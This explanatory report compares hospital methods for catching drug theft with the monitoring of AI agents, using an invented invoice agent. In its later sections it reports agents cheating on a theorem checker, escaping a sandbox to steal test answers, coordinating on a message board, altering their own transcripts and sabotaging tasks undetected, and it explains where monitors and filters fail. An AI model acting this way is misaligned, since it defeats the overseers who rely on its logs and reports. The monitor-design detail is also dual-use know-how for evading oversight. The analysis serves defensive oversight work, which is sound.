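To check what the payment bought, the auditor can count the pumps in the storeroom. If the pumps have already gone to the wards, the auditor can ask the nurses whether they have them, much as a hospital asks patients whether their pain went away. To check the bank account, the auditor can call the supplier at the number in the contract rather than the one on the invoice, which a fraudster could have faked. When the evidence is in a computer system, the auditor should look at it directly instead of asking AP-3 what it contains.

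The inspection has to cover the content as well as the label, because a fentanyl vial refilled with saline can still carry its original label. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case, in which an agent found it could change the meaning of the symbols in a mathematical theorem. The wording stayed the same, so the automatic checker detected no problem, but the theorem was now trivially true.

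A checker who hasn't seen AP-3's answer redoes the payment decision from the original invoice, purchase order and delivery record. This works like a blind count. The checker can be another AI model, but a person should redo some of the same decisions because the two models might make the same mistake.

To measure cheating, Vaid used a program to flag suspicious code, then had AI readers review all the flagged submissions and a random 10% of the rest. The readers didn't know which experimental condition each submission came from. In the first experiment, they confirmed only 78% of the flags, so Vaid revised the program. An auditor needs the sample of unflagged work to find cheating that the program missed, because reviewing the flagged work reveals only false alarms.

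A random sample is less likely to catch an agent that pays one false invoice than a nurse who steals every shift. If the hospital redoes the work on 1 in 20 of AP-3's payments, it has only a 5% chance of catching a single false one. The hospital should check every large payment and sample the small ones. It should draw the sample after AP-3 has finished, so that the agent can't take extra care over the sampled payments.

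Some work has no single right answer. Two careful doctors may summarise the same chart differently, so a checker should compare specific facts, such as the patient's allergies and drug doses, instead of the wording. Inspecting the result won't reveal whether the agent copied data or made a change and then undid it. A check made after a payment may come too late to recover the money, so the hospital should count the items in its largest purchases, such as pumps, before it pays.

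## How hospitals search their records for unusual behaviour

Random testing spreads effort evenly over honest and dishonest staff, so hospitals also search their records for people who behave differently from their colleagues to decide whose work needs a closer look. They often start with a monthly report from the dispensing cabinets that compares each nurse's withdrawals with those of her peers.

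### The monthly report

The report measures the difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation shows how widely a group's numbers spread around their average. Each nurse gets a score:

score = (her withdrawals − group average) ÷ standard deviation

The hospital chooses a threshold, often two or three, and looks into anyone who scores above it. In the invented example below, ten nurses on one ward withdraw an average of 23 vials of fentanyl each in a month, with a standard deviation of 8.4.

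| Nurse | Vials withdrawn | Vials her patients received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight colleagues | 17 to 23 each | All of them | −0.7 to 0 |
| Nurse who steals | 24 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Nurse with burns patients | 46 | 46 | 2.7 |

With a threshold of two, the hospital would flag anyone who withdrew 40 vials or more. It would question the nurse who gave every vial to a patient in severe pain and overlook the one who kept six for herself.

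The burns nurse also makes the thief harder to detect, because her 46 vials raise both the average and the standard deviation. Without her in the calculation, the thief's score would rise to 1.5, still below the threshold.

In a small group, an extreme value greatly inflates the standard deviation it is measured against, so nobody in a group of n people can score higher than (n − 1)/√n. For ten nurses the limit is 2.85, so a hospital with a threshold of three would never flag any of them, however many vials they took. If two of the ten withdrew equally large amounts, neither could score above 1.9.

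In a large group, the report flags many honest people. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of staff will score more than two standard deviations above the average by chance. A hospital with 1,000 nurses would flag about 23 every month even if nobody was stealing.

Hospitals can make the comparison fairer by counting vials per shift or per patient, or by comparing burns nurses only with each other. Software can also choose the group. *Artificial Intelligence Monitoring Workers at AHS*, an article critical of management at a Californian hospital system, quotes a training slide which says that a product from BD, the drug cabinet manufacturer, compares each clinician with a "dynamically selected peer group". If that group treated similar patients, the comparison would probably clear the burns nurse. But if the software grouped people by how much they withdraw, it might also clear a thief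 by comparing her with others who withdraw a lot.

A thief can also stay below the threshold on purpose. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company that sells software for detecting diversion, points out that thieves can spread their thefts over several drugs, strengths and locations, and that a monthly report may use data up to four weeks old. The company has an interest in criticising these reports because it sells an alternative, but its first point follows from how the score works, since six stolen vials of one drug are easier to notice than two vials each of three drugs.

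Comparing nurses with their peers, however well chosen, wouldn't catch one who steals her patients' doses. *Drug Diversion in Healthcare* (2007), by the American patient safety organisation ECRI, gives the example of a nurse who withdraws two tablets that combine oxycodone with acetaminophen, a mild painkiller. On the way to the patient's room, she swaps them for plain acetaminophen from home. She withdraws no more than her colleagues do, so the cabinet's reports look normal. The only sign is that the patient complains of more pain.

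### Looking for odd transactions

Counting suspicious events instead of vials avoids some of these problems. Staff who treat sicker patients need to withdraw more fentanyl, but they have no more reason than others to withdraw it for a patient who has already left the operating room. Epstein, Gratch and colleagues used this idea to monitor anaesthesia staff at Thomas Jefferson University in Philadelphia (*Validation of a System to Detect Scheduled Drug Diversion*, 2011).

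Newswise's press release *Data from Drug-Dispensing Carts Can Lead to Identification of Drug Abusers* (2011) reports a study in which researchers downloaded monthly records of the controlled drugs that staff had taken from automated carts. They counted each person's "atypical transactions", such as withdrawals for patients who had left the operating room. If someone's count was more than two standard deviations above the mean, they reviewed that person's records by hand.

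Over four years, this process led them to two people who were stealing drugs without anyone suspecting them. One had exploited a weakness in the cart's software. Both eventually confessed and entered treatment. A third person had a high count, but the investigation found careless record-keeping instead of theft. The researchers also checked two staff members who had used recreational drugs outside work, and found no evidence that either was stealing from the hospital.

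Finding two unsuspected thieves is good evidence that the method can work. It is harder to tell how many honest people it flagged. The release lists the careless record-keeper as the only false positive, but it leaves out anyone whose high count the researchers could explain with a quick review. The release also can't show how many thieves the system missed. Epstein and colleagues warn against confronting anyone based only on the system's output.

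Searching records for unusual behaviour works best where honest staff keep good records. NADDI's *A daily audit of EHR and dispensing machines revealed documentation mistakes*, published by an association of drug diversion investigators, describes a New York hospital where 33% of controlled-substance transactions had discrepancies. Staff blamed about a quarter of these on incorrect entries in the electronic chart, and nearly as many on failing to dispose of a drug correctly. When one transaction in three has a discrepancy, a single discrepancy is very weak evidence of theft. About four months of daily audits brought the rate down to 13%, which should make real thefts easier to find.

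### Machine learning at ten hospitals

Knight and colleagues tried to improve on the monthly report by using machine learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples how to classify records. They applied it to the combined records of ten hospitals in four health systems.

Knight and his co-authors had a stake in the study's result. Knight was chief executive of Invistics, which sold the software, and three of his co-authors worked for health systems that took part. *Drugs stolen from hospitals remains a stubborn problem*, a Politico article by Svirnovskiy (2024), reports that the US National Institute on Drug Abuse had given Invistics more than $2.1 million to develop the system.

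The researchers chose ten features of a transaction that might point to theft:

| Type | Features | Why they might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Staff gave the dose, or disposed of the waste, more than four hours after the withdrawal | A delay leaves time to swap or tamper with the drug |
| Quantity | Nobody charted the dose, or charted only part of it; staff accounted for only part of the leftovers; staff wasted a full dose, or wasted several doses together | Some of the drug may be missing, or the waste record may be false |
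| Practice | One person handed the drug to another; staff gave drugs in the wrong order, or charted the wrong drug | Someone may have swapped the drug or falsified the chart |

The nurse in ECRI's example could avoid all ten by giving the swapped tablets promptly and charting the dose in full.

To label transactions as high-risk or low-risk for training the program, the researchers first used experienced investigators' rankings of the features. The program did well, but largely because it had learned to reproduce the investigators' opinions. The researchers then switched to a rule that labelled a transaction high-risk if its risk score was in the top 2%. They trained the program on 60% of a sample and tested it on the other 40%. It classified 96.3% of transactions correctly, with a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 95.9%.

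They then tested the program on old records. Three of the health systems listed 22 nurses they had already caught stealing, but the researchers running the test didn't know who the nurses were. The program searched 8 to 24 months of records, which contained 27.9 million transactions by 20,796 nurses, pharmacy staff and anaesthesia clinicians. For each of the 22, the researchers compared the date of the first high-risk transaction with the date the hospital first detected the theft.

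The program flagged all 22 before the hospitals had:

| Health system | Nurses caught | Mean days earlier | Median days earlier | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piedmont Healthcare | 9 | 288 | 291 | 25 to 579 |
| Scripps Health | 7 | 71 | 86 | 7 to 144 |
| Third system, unnamed | 6 | 71 | 61 | 31 to 151 |
| All three | 22 | 160 | 74 | 7 to 579 |

The overall mean is more than twice the median because of a few very long gaps. Five nurses at Piedmont account for nearly two-thirds of all the days gained, so 74 days is a better guide to the typical case.

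### What the 96.3% measures

MedCity News reported the accuracy figure in March 2022 under the headline *Machine learning successfully tracks drugs stolen from hospitals faster and with minimal error*. Two years later, Svirnovskiy wrote that the tool had flagged transactions at high risk of theft with more than 96% accuracy. A hospital manager could easily take this to mean that 96% of the tool's flags are correct.

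The 96.3% measures how often the program agreed with labels from the top-2% rule, not with confirmed thefts. If a nurse charted a dose five hours late because of an emergency, the rule might label the transaction high-risk, and the program's score would rise if it did the same. A program that copied the rule perfectly would score 100% even if the rule had nothing to do with theft. The rule would also label 2% of transactions high-risk in a hospital where nobody stole anything.

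The figure also comes from a sample with an unusually high share of high-risk transactions. These are rare, so Knight and colleagues included extra ones to give the program more to learn from. The overall accuracy is about halfway between the sensitivity and the specificity, which suggests that roughly half of the test sample was high-risk.

In ordinary records, the same error rates would produce many more false alarms. Out of 10,000 transactions, the rule would label 200 high-risk, and the program would flag 193 of them. It would also flag about 402 (4.1%) of the other 9,800. Only about a third of its flags would be on transactions the rule labelled high-risk, and nobody knows how many of those would be thefts.

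### Whether the early flags mean anything

The test on the 22 nurses is more informative, because the hospitals had confirmed that these nurses were stealing. But it counts a nurse as detected as soon as the program flags one transaction, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing how often the program flags everyone else.

If the program flagged 2% of the historical data, it produced about 557,000 flags, or about 27 per clinician. Clinicians at Piedmont had more transactions on average, so they would have received about 56 flags each, or roughly two a month. If those flags were spread at random, a typical Piedmont clinician would have at least a 70% chance of getting one within the first three weeks. An early flag on a thief is therefore weak evidence that the program had detected a theft.

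The dates of the first flags fit this explanation. Half of the 22 nurses were first flagged within a month of the start of the data. Four of the nine at Piedmont were flagged within three weeks, one of them at 36 minutes past midnight on 1 January 2015. Four of the seven at Scripps were flagged within about two weeks, and three of the six at the third system within the first month.

Some of these nurses may already have been stealing by then. Knight and colleagues note that the program might have caught a few of them sooner with older data. But the early dates would look much the same if the program also flagged most honest nurses in the first month. The researchers had the data to check this by picking 22 other nurses at random and recording when each was first flagged, but they reported first-flag dates only for the known thieves.

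The flags probably weren't spread evenly. A thief might collect hundreds while most of her colleagues had only a few. The software also shows which clinicians have raised the most concern and compares them with others on the same unit, so an investigator wouldn't have to look into every flag. This might find thieves well before a monthly report would. However, the study measured the time to the first flag, and a thief would stand out from her peers only later. The software's real lead over a monthly report was therefore probably shorter than 74 days in a typical case, though it's impossible to tell by how much.

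The 22 nurses are also a selected group, because the hospitals had caught all of them by other means, such as cabinet reports and colleagues' suspicions. Thieves whom those methods missed couldn't be in the test. Even if the 22 were typical of all thieves, a program that misses about one thief in eight could still have caught all 22.

Some evidence suggests that the software can find thefts nobody knew about. An early analysis helped two of the health systems identify several incidents, which prompted the researchers to expand the study. They don't report how many honest people the hospitals investigated.

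Knight and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, which is that they "tested sensitivity, not specificity". They wrote that they were working on a version with fewer alerts, and promised to publish further research on false alarms and on previously unknown thefts. Neither set of results appears to have come out.

False alarms matter because most staff are honest. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 1,000 nurses are stealing drugs, and software flags all ten along with 5% of the others. About 50 of the 60 nurses flagged would be innocent. A second version that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the honest nurses would flag about five innocent people along with the ten thieves. Both versions catch every thief, so researchers who tested them only on known thieves wouldn't see the difference in false alarms.

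### The Erlanger case

Wolters Kluwer has since bought the software and sells it as Sentri7. The Tennessee nurse anaesthetist who stole leftover fentanyl in 2025 worked at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga, which was using the software at the time. In June 2026, CBS News published a KFF Health News account of the case, which drew on an order from the Tennessee Board of Nursing.

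The software raised no alarm for months. Around 30 June, colleagues saw the nurse anaesthetist slurring his words and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test, and the hospital fired him.

The hospital then audited his records from March to June. It found about five cases where Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, and other inconsistencies between withdrawals and waste records that the software should have caught. He said he was stealing daily by June, so he must have taken fentanyl far more than five times. Many of the thefts may have left no gap in the records, because he could have recorded the stolen drug as waste.

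In its order, the nursing board attributed the failure to an "initial learning phase" but gave no details. Kristy Drollinger, a Wolters Kluwer executive who spoke about the software in general, denied that it has such a phase and said the company trains it on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data.

Terri Vidals, the founder of Rxpert Solutions, suspects that the hospital made a mistake in using the software. Stealing leftover drugs is one of the best-known methods of diversion, and Vidals called detecting it "the most basics of basics" for a product like this. A set-up error, such as failing to connect one of the operating rooms' data sources, could explain why the software missed the thefts.

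Jacob Smith, a pharmacist in charge of drug security at Johns Hopkins Medicine, has found that such software works well in emergency rooms and intensive care but less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and chart drugs differently. He thinks people need to watch operating rooms more closely.

Smith's explanation fits the published evidence best. The known thieves in the test by Knight and colleagues were all on the nursing staff, so the study provides little evidence that the software can catch an anaesthetist. But Smith was speaking from experience elsewhere, and the public evidence doesn't establish what went wrong at Erlanger. The hospital declined to comment, Wolters Kluwer declined to answer questions about the case, and two state agencies said they had no other documents about it.

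Colleagues caught the nurse anaesthetist only after he had been stealing for four months and was visibly impaired at work. Other hospitals have been slow to act on what staff saw. The Lund Report's *Before Asante deaths and drug diversion went public* (2026) describes a federal investigation of the Medford tap-water case. Employees repeatedly noticed troubling behaviour by the accused nurse and recorded some of it on video, but hospital leaders took 18 months to connect the situation to a surge in blood infections.

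### Selling software without publishing its errors

Two products dominate the American market. Bluesight says that more than 1,500 hospitals use its program, ControlCheck. Wolters Kluwer says that 700 use its Sentri7 clinical surveillance programs. According to CBS News, these programs don't always include the diversion software, so fewer than 700 hospitals may be using Sentri7 to look for theft.

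According to Svirnovskiy, staff at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis used to monitor about 15% of drug transactions, and their software now examines all of them. The earlier check was unlikely to catch a thief whose withdrawals fell in the other 85%.

Fear of penalties is another reason. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that two California facilities agreed in March 2026 to pay $3.2 million over at least 628 alleged violations of controlled-substance rules. Smith told KFF Health News that the software companies promise "cost avoidance" instead of a return on investment. A hospital that is never fined can't easily tell whether the software protected it.

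In a Wolters Kluwer survey that Svirnovskiy cites, more than half of the hospital leaders who used AI to track theft were "very confident" in their methods, compared with 23% of those who didn't. The survey measured confidence, not how well the methods worked, and a program that misses thefts without anyone noticing could make managers overconfident.

Buyers have little other evidence. In *Simplify drug diversion monitoring and compliance*, Wolters Kluwer promises earlier detection, more reconciled transactions and faster investigations, but a hospital could get all three from a program that also flags many innocent people. The 2022 study may not describe the current product well either, since it used ten features and Drollinger says Sentri7 now monitors about 60 signs of risk.

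Failures of this software rarely become public. American hospitals have to report stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but those reports are confidential and don't have to mention software. Hospitals also don't have to disclose that they use the software or that it has failed. Three diversion-prevention specialists told KFF Health News that they had never seen a public record of a failure like Erlanger's. David Rastall, a neurologist and AI researcher at Johns Hopkins, warned that this secrecy allows errors to be hidden instead of fixed, so other hospitals may repeat them.

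Some of the missing evidence probably already exists. Knight and colleagues write that when staff at the ten hospitals investigate a flagged transaction, they record whether the alert was accurate, and the company uses their answers to improve the software. Counting those answers would give hospitals a false-alarm figure based on investigations instead of the top-2% rule, though it wouldn't reveal the thefts that the software missed.

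## Searching AI agents' logs for unusual behaviour

The monthly drug cabinet report compares each nurse's withdrawals with her colleagues', which works only if theirs are a good guide to what hers should be. A hospital that searches an agent's log also needs a baseline of normal behaviour. This could be the agent's own history, the behaviour of other agents on the same task, or a written description of what the task requires.

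### Choosing a baseline

An agent's own past behaviour is the easiest baseline to collect. If AP-3, the hospital's invoice agent, has looked up a delivery record before almost every payment for three months, a payment without a lookup should trigger an alert. But if the hospital moves AP-3 to a newer AI model, its behaviour may change suddenly, and comparing it with the old baseline won't show whether the new behaviour is a problem.

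The number of flags can change a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. An alert threshold based on Sol's record would be too lax for Astra. Astra is also less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a monitor that relies on that reasoning might miss more misbehaviour. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better, but a hospital that watched only the number of flags couldn't tell whether a drop came from better behaviour or from misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

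New models can also fail in new ways. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned.

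Even without an update, an agent's past behaviour can be a poor baseline. If AP-3 has skipped the delivery check since its first day, skipping it looks normal. AP-3's workload might also vary, from 30 payments on most days to 400 at the end of the month. A general office assistant might book travel one day and delete hundreds of old files the next, so a monitor that flagged every departure from its routine would raise alerts constantly.

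Comparing AP-3 with other agents on the same task avoids some of this, because the end of the month affects them all. Copies of one model are in some ways better peers for comparison than nurses, because they have the same training and instructions. If one copy in ten sends money to a strange account, the cause is probably something only that copy read, such as a fraudulent email.

But copies also share the same tendencies. Suppose ten copies of AP-3 each receive a blurry invoice, and each buys a scanning subscription that nobody asked for. The average is one subscription per copy and the standard deviation is zero, so no copy stands out. The monthly report's score is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

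Something similar could have happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the test's answers. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that about 1,200 agents worked together on a message board and about 700 took part in the attack. If a monitor had scored each of the 1,200 as 1 for attacking and 0 for staying out, the attackers would have been 0.8 standard deviations above the average and the others 1.2 below it, so the agents that stayed out would have looked more unusual than the attackers.

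A hospital could add a different company's model to the comparison group. Vaid's experiments on cheating suggest this might help, since some models cheated much less than others. However, two models may do the same honest work differently, which would cause false alarms.

A written description of the task doesn't depend on how any agent behaves. If AP-3's description is "pay approved suppliers when the invoice, purchase order and delivery record match", all ten scanning subscriptions violate it.

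It is hard to write a description that is precise enough. A clerk who asks an agent to "sort out the supplier backlog" hasn't said whether it may cancel orders. In OpenAI's cybersecurity test, hacking was the task, so a useful description would have had to specify which computers the agents could attack. A dishonest clerk could also write a description that permits the misuse. And even if each action fits the description, their combined effect may not. Surapani and colleagues consider "aggregation bounds", roughly limits on what permitted actions can add up to, one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

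Users' reactions can reveal problems that nobody thought to describe. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI used AI models to find unexpected misbehaviour from users' responses. This resembles asking patients whether their pain went away, and both methods depend on the person noticing that something is wrong.

A hospital should probably start with the written description, since it can still expose misuse when every copy of the agent misbehaves.

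### An auditing system step by step

Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University built a system that takes this approach. It first copies the agent's actions, written reasoning and exchanges with other systems into storage that the agent can't change.

Fixed rules then check each action before it happens. Some rules match a single action, such as a particular kind of command, and others match a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. For AP-3, a rule might select every change to a supplier's bank details, or any payment that follows an email from an unknown sender. Fixed rules need very little computing power, so the system can apply them to every action.

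When a rule selects an action, the agent waits while a language model reviews it. The reviewer gets the task description, the agent's most recent log entries and a description of the rules that selected the action. It sees the agent's commands, messages and reasoning in full, but the system shortens ordinary material such as web pages to save money. The reviewer then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious, and cites the log entries that support the label.

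The system flags the agent after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones. It then blocks the action, shuts the agent down and keeps the reviewer's explanation as an incident report.

Zhang and colleagues didn't write most of the rules by hand. They began with one broad rule that selected any action that could change something or send information out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, then revised the rules and the reviewer's instructions over five rounds, using examples of harmful runs that the system had missed and harmless runs that it had flagged. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised this score:

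score = sensitivity − false-alarm rate − 0.1 × (cost ÷ starting cost)

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that the system flags, or one minus the specificity. By the fifth round, the system flagged 95% of the harmful runs it had practised on and 7.5% of the harmless ones, at 46% of the starting cost. That gives 0.95 − 0.075 − 0.046 = 0.829, up from 0.325 at the start.

Half of the practice runs were harmful, and the score would be a poor guide for a hospital where misuse is rare. It treats one percentage point of false alarms as no worse than one point of lost sensitivity. In a hospital with 10,000 sessions a day, one of them misuse, an extra point of false alarms would flag 100 more innocent sessions every day, while a lost point of sensitivity would miss one more case of misuse every 100 days.

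### What the system caught

The final test used recordings of AI agents doing office work from OpenAgentSafety, a public collection. The test included 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones, all on tasks not used to develop the system. Costs are in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

| Method | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Reviews per run | Tokens per run |
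|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rule and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Revised rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system caught 59 of the 81 harmful runs. The reviewer caught 66 when it looked at everything, but used more than three times as many tokens. The original version reviewed almost three times as many actions as the revised one but caught half as many harmful runs, so better instructions for the reviewer probably explain much of the improvement.

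The revised system missed ten harmful runs that the full review caught. In five, the rules didn't select the action that mattered. In the other five, the reviewer saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

Anthropic's safety filters rejected 15 of the 347 review requests, apparently because the logs contained harmful material. In one case, the trigger was the word "silently" in a task about taking screenshots. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the 59 detections were based only on a refusal. Without those 14, the system's sensitivity could be as low as 55.6%.

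Hall and Thompson (2026) had similar trouble in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* They tried to use Fable 5 and Opus 5, two other Anthropic models, as auditors, but both refused to review the logs. A hospital can treat a refusal as an alert, but it should count refusals separately from other alerts because a provider might change its filters without warning.

The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The 5.9% is based on only four flagged harmless runs, and in an earlier check the same system flagged 8 of 33 harmless runs (24%). Zhang and colleagues also excluded runs when two labelling methods disagreed, which probably removed many of the borderline cases that a real monitor would have to judge.

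In the researchers' two simulations, the system raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full review. But those runs contained little that could have triggered the rules. The researchers suggest that future tests include harmless runs with legitimate sensitive operations, which a hospital's invoice agent would perform all day.

### Why most alerts are false

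Suppose a hospital's agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one of those sessions involves misuse. A monitor with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate would probably catch it, but would also flag about 100 of the 9,999 legitimate sessions, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be real. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each alert, a day's alerts would take about 25 hours.

The hospital could pass those alerts through a second filter, with 95% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate. If the two filters make unrelated mistakes, the results look like this:

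| | All sessions | After one filter | After two filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Legitimate sessions | 9,999 | 100 | 2 |
| Share that is misuse | 0.01% | 0.9% | 31% |

Checking three alerts takes 45 minutes a day, which one person could manage. Over 100 days, the filters would catch about 90 of the 100 misuses and raise about 200 false alarms. Of the ten or so missed, about five would never reach the second filter because the first one didn't flag them, and the second would wrongly discard the rest.

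The 31% also depends on how common misuse is, which nobody knows. If one session in 100,000 involved misuse, only about 4% of the alerts from the same two filters would be real.

Some published monitors have false-alarm rates well above 1%. At 5.9%, the revised Purdue system would flag about 590 legitimate sessions a day and interrupt them all, because it shuts down any agent it flags. Hall and Thompson tested several AI models on logs that people had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. At that rate, the hospital would still get about 500 false alarms a day. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors don't seem feasible where catching nearly every case is very important, but could be extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is.

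That kind of estimate could help with the problem of identical copies. Suppose a monitor with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate searches for skipped delivery checks and flags 12.5% of AP-3's sessions. The hospital can correct the figure for the monitor's known errors:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.125 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 10% as the estimated share of sessions that skipped the check. The hospital wouldn't know exactly which sessions these were, but it would know that AP-3 repeatedly skips the check, even if every copy does the same. The method fails for very rare misuse, because a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would be larger than the rate of misuse being measured.

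### When two filters make the same mistakes

The 31% figure assumes that the second filter wrongly flags only 2% of the legitimate sessions that the first one flagged. The rate could be higher because those sessions are unusual, such as an urgent Sunday payment to a new oxygen supplier, and the features that led one model to flag them may lead another to do the same. If the second filter also flagged half of them, about 50 false alarms would remain each day and only about 2% of alerts would be real.

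Filters built on similar models are more likely to have this problem, because those models may have been trained on much of the same text. In the Purdue system, Claude Sonnet 5.5 both revised the rules and reviewed the actions they selected, so the rules partly reflect what the model already tends to flag. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often the two stages make the same mistakes, so their results don't show how independent the stages are.

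Two reviewers may also believe the same misleading explanation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used AI models to analyse the logs from the Hugging Face attack. Hall and Thompson report that METR found GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, according to OpenAI's technical report. METR's observation doesn't prove that a model is especially lenient towards its own copies, and Hall and Thompson are still studying whether a company's models can fairly audit one another.

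The hospital can make the filters more independent by giving them different evidence. One could read AP-3's log while the other compares the payment with the bank statement and the delivery record. A persuasive but false explanation in the log wouldn't affect the second filter.

The hospital could measure how often the filters share false alarms by running both on several thousand sessions that people have checked and found legitimate. If the second filter flags about 2% of the sessions that the first one flagged, the calculation above is reasonable. If it flags 40%, the hospital should expect about 40 false alarms a day and staff for that.

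### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that monitor the company's internal use of its models, followed by a human response. The layers are activation probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

An activation probe is a small program that looks for patterns in the numbers a model calculates while it works. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that can detect it as it happens with little computation. Goodfire sells tools for studying the inside of AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. If probes work well, they could complement a reviewer that reads logs, because the two would use different evidence. But a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually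 can't see the model's internal numbers, so it would have to rely on its provider to run the probes.

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* that it monitors Astra's full sessions inside the company, including the written reasoning. It also monitors all external use in which Astra has access to tools, at "significant compute cost". The company regards monitoring as a second line of defence, after training the model to behave well.

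According to LLMBase, a website about AI models, an earlier version of the monitor, which OpenAI described in March 2026, reviewed programming agents' sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. It raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, and people then had to review them. It also flagged every session that employees had reported. This result is encouraging but, like the test on 22 known thieves, it can't show how much misbehaviour went unnoticed.

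A 30-minute delay before review may be acceptable for a programming agent whose work someone checks before using it. It would be much too long for AP-3 if the agent had no spending cap, because it could pay out $600,000 a minute, or $18 million before the review.

Reading an agent's reasoning also has limits. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without being noticed. These tests don't show that Astra does this in ordinary use, but OpenAI takes the trend seriously and says auditors need methods that go beyond the written reasoning.

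The July attack exposed a simpler weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the cybersecurity test so that the results would show what the models could really do, and the monitor it now uses wasn't running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes the company's statement that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents used the message board, but OpenAI was judging its own system after it knew what had happened. Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board as early as late May, so the company also missed warnings that didn't depend on the monitor.

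### Where agents are easier to search than staff

Searching an agent's logs is in some ways easier than searching hospital records for drug theft. A dispensing cabinet records when a nurse took fentanyl, but nothing records what she did with it on the way to the patient. An agent's log can include every tool call and every result, if the agent cannot bypass the logging.

The hospital can also read the clerk's request, AP-3's standing instructions and every email that AP-3 opened, whereas it can't inspect a nurse's reasons for withdrawing a drug. If AP-3 paid a strange account, an auditor could search the request, instructions and emails for the account number and might find the email that supplied it.

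A hospital can rerun an AI agent's session to see whether the agent misbehaves again, which it can't do with a nurse's shift. An auditor would load the saved inputs into an isolated copy of the accounting system, connect it to a fake bank and start the same version of the agent. The auditor would need to do this several times, because AI models don't always respond in the same way. If the agent paid a strange account in 18 of 20 reruns with a suspicious email and in none of 20 without it, the email almost certainly caused the payment. Rare behaviour takes more reruns to detect, since an agent that misbehaves in 7% of sessions has a 23% chance of behaving normally in all 20.

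Reruns can also replace some of the history lost in a model update. Before moving AP-3 to a new model, the hospital could give the new version last month's invoices and record how it handles them. However, the new version might behave differently with real money if it could tell that the invoices were old.

All three advantages require preparation. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board to work with. Henry reports that METR found agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out better forgeries it had missed. METR also couldn't rerun anything on the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to that model.

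Analysing the logs was also expensive. Hall and Thompson put METR's spending on AI models at roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript, although some of that went on reading the message board. A hospital would rarely face logs this long, but it could easily lose access to an old model when the provider retires it. Before relying on reruns, the hospital should find out how long the provider will keep each version available.

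## Investigating an alert and acting on it

When software flags a nurse, she may have stolen drugs, kept careless records or simply had the sickest patients. The hospital has to protect patients and save the evidence before it knows which explanation is true.

### How a hospital investigates

Under ASHP's 2016 guidelines, hospitals should immediately remove a suspect's access to controlled substances and restore it only after the investigation. The Mayo Clinic has been more flexible. Dillon (2014), in *Drug Diversion Prevention*, describes a response team that meets within 24 hours, reviews the evidence and recommends a next step, such as an interview or further monitoring. Monitoring a nurse while she still has access can produce better evidence, because losing her cabinet login would alert her that someone suspects her. But if she is replacing patients' painkillers with saline, more patients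 may be left in pain with each shift she works.

The hospital also has to save evidence that could disappear, such as camera footage and used syringes. *10 Ways to Halt Drug Diversion by Healthcare Workers* (Clark, 2014) describes a Mayo nurse who took fentanyl from a cabinet and handed it, with a syringe, to a colleague who had eagerly offered to give the dose. The nurse then noticed her colleague using a different syringe. The response team sent that syringe to a laboratory, which found no fentanyl in it. Without the syringe, the hospital would have had only the two nurses' conflicting accounts.

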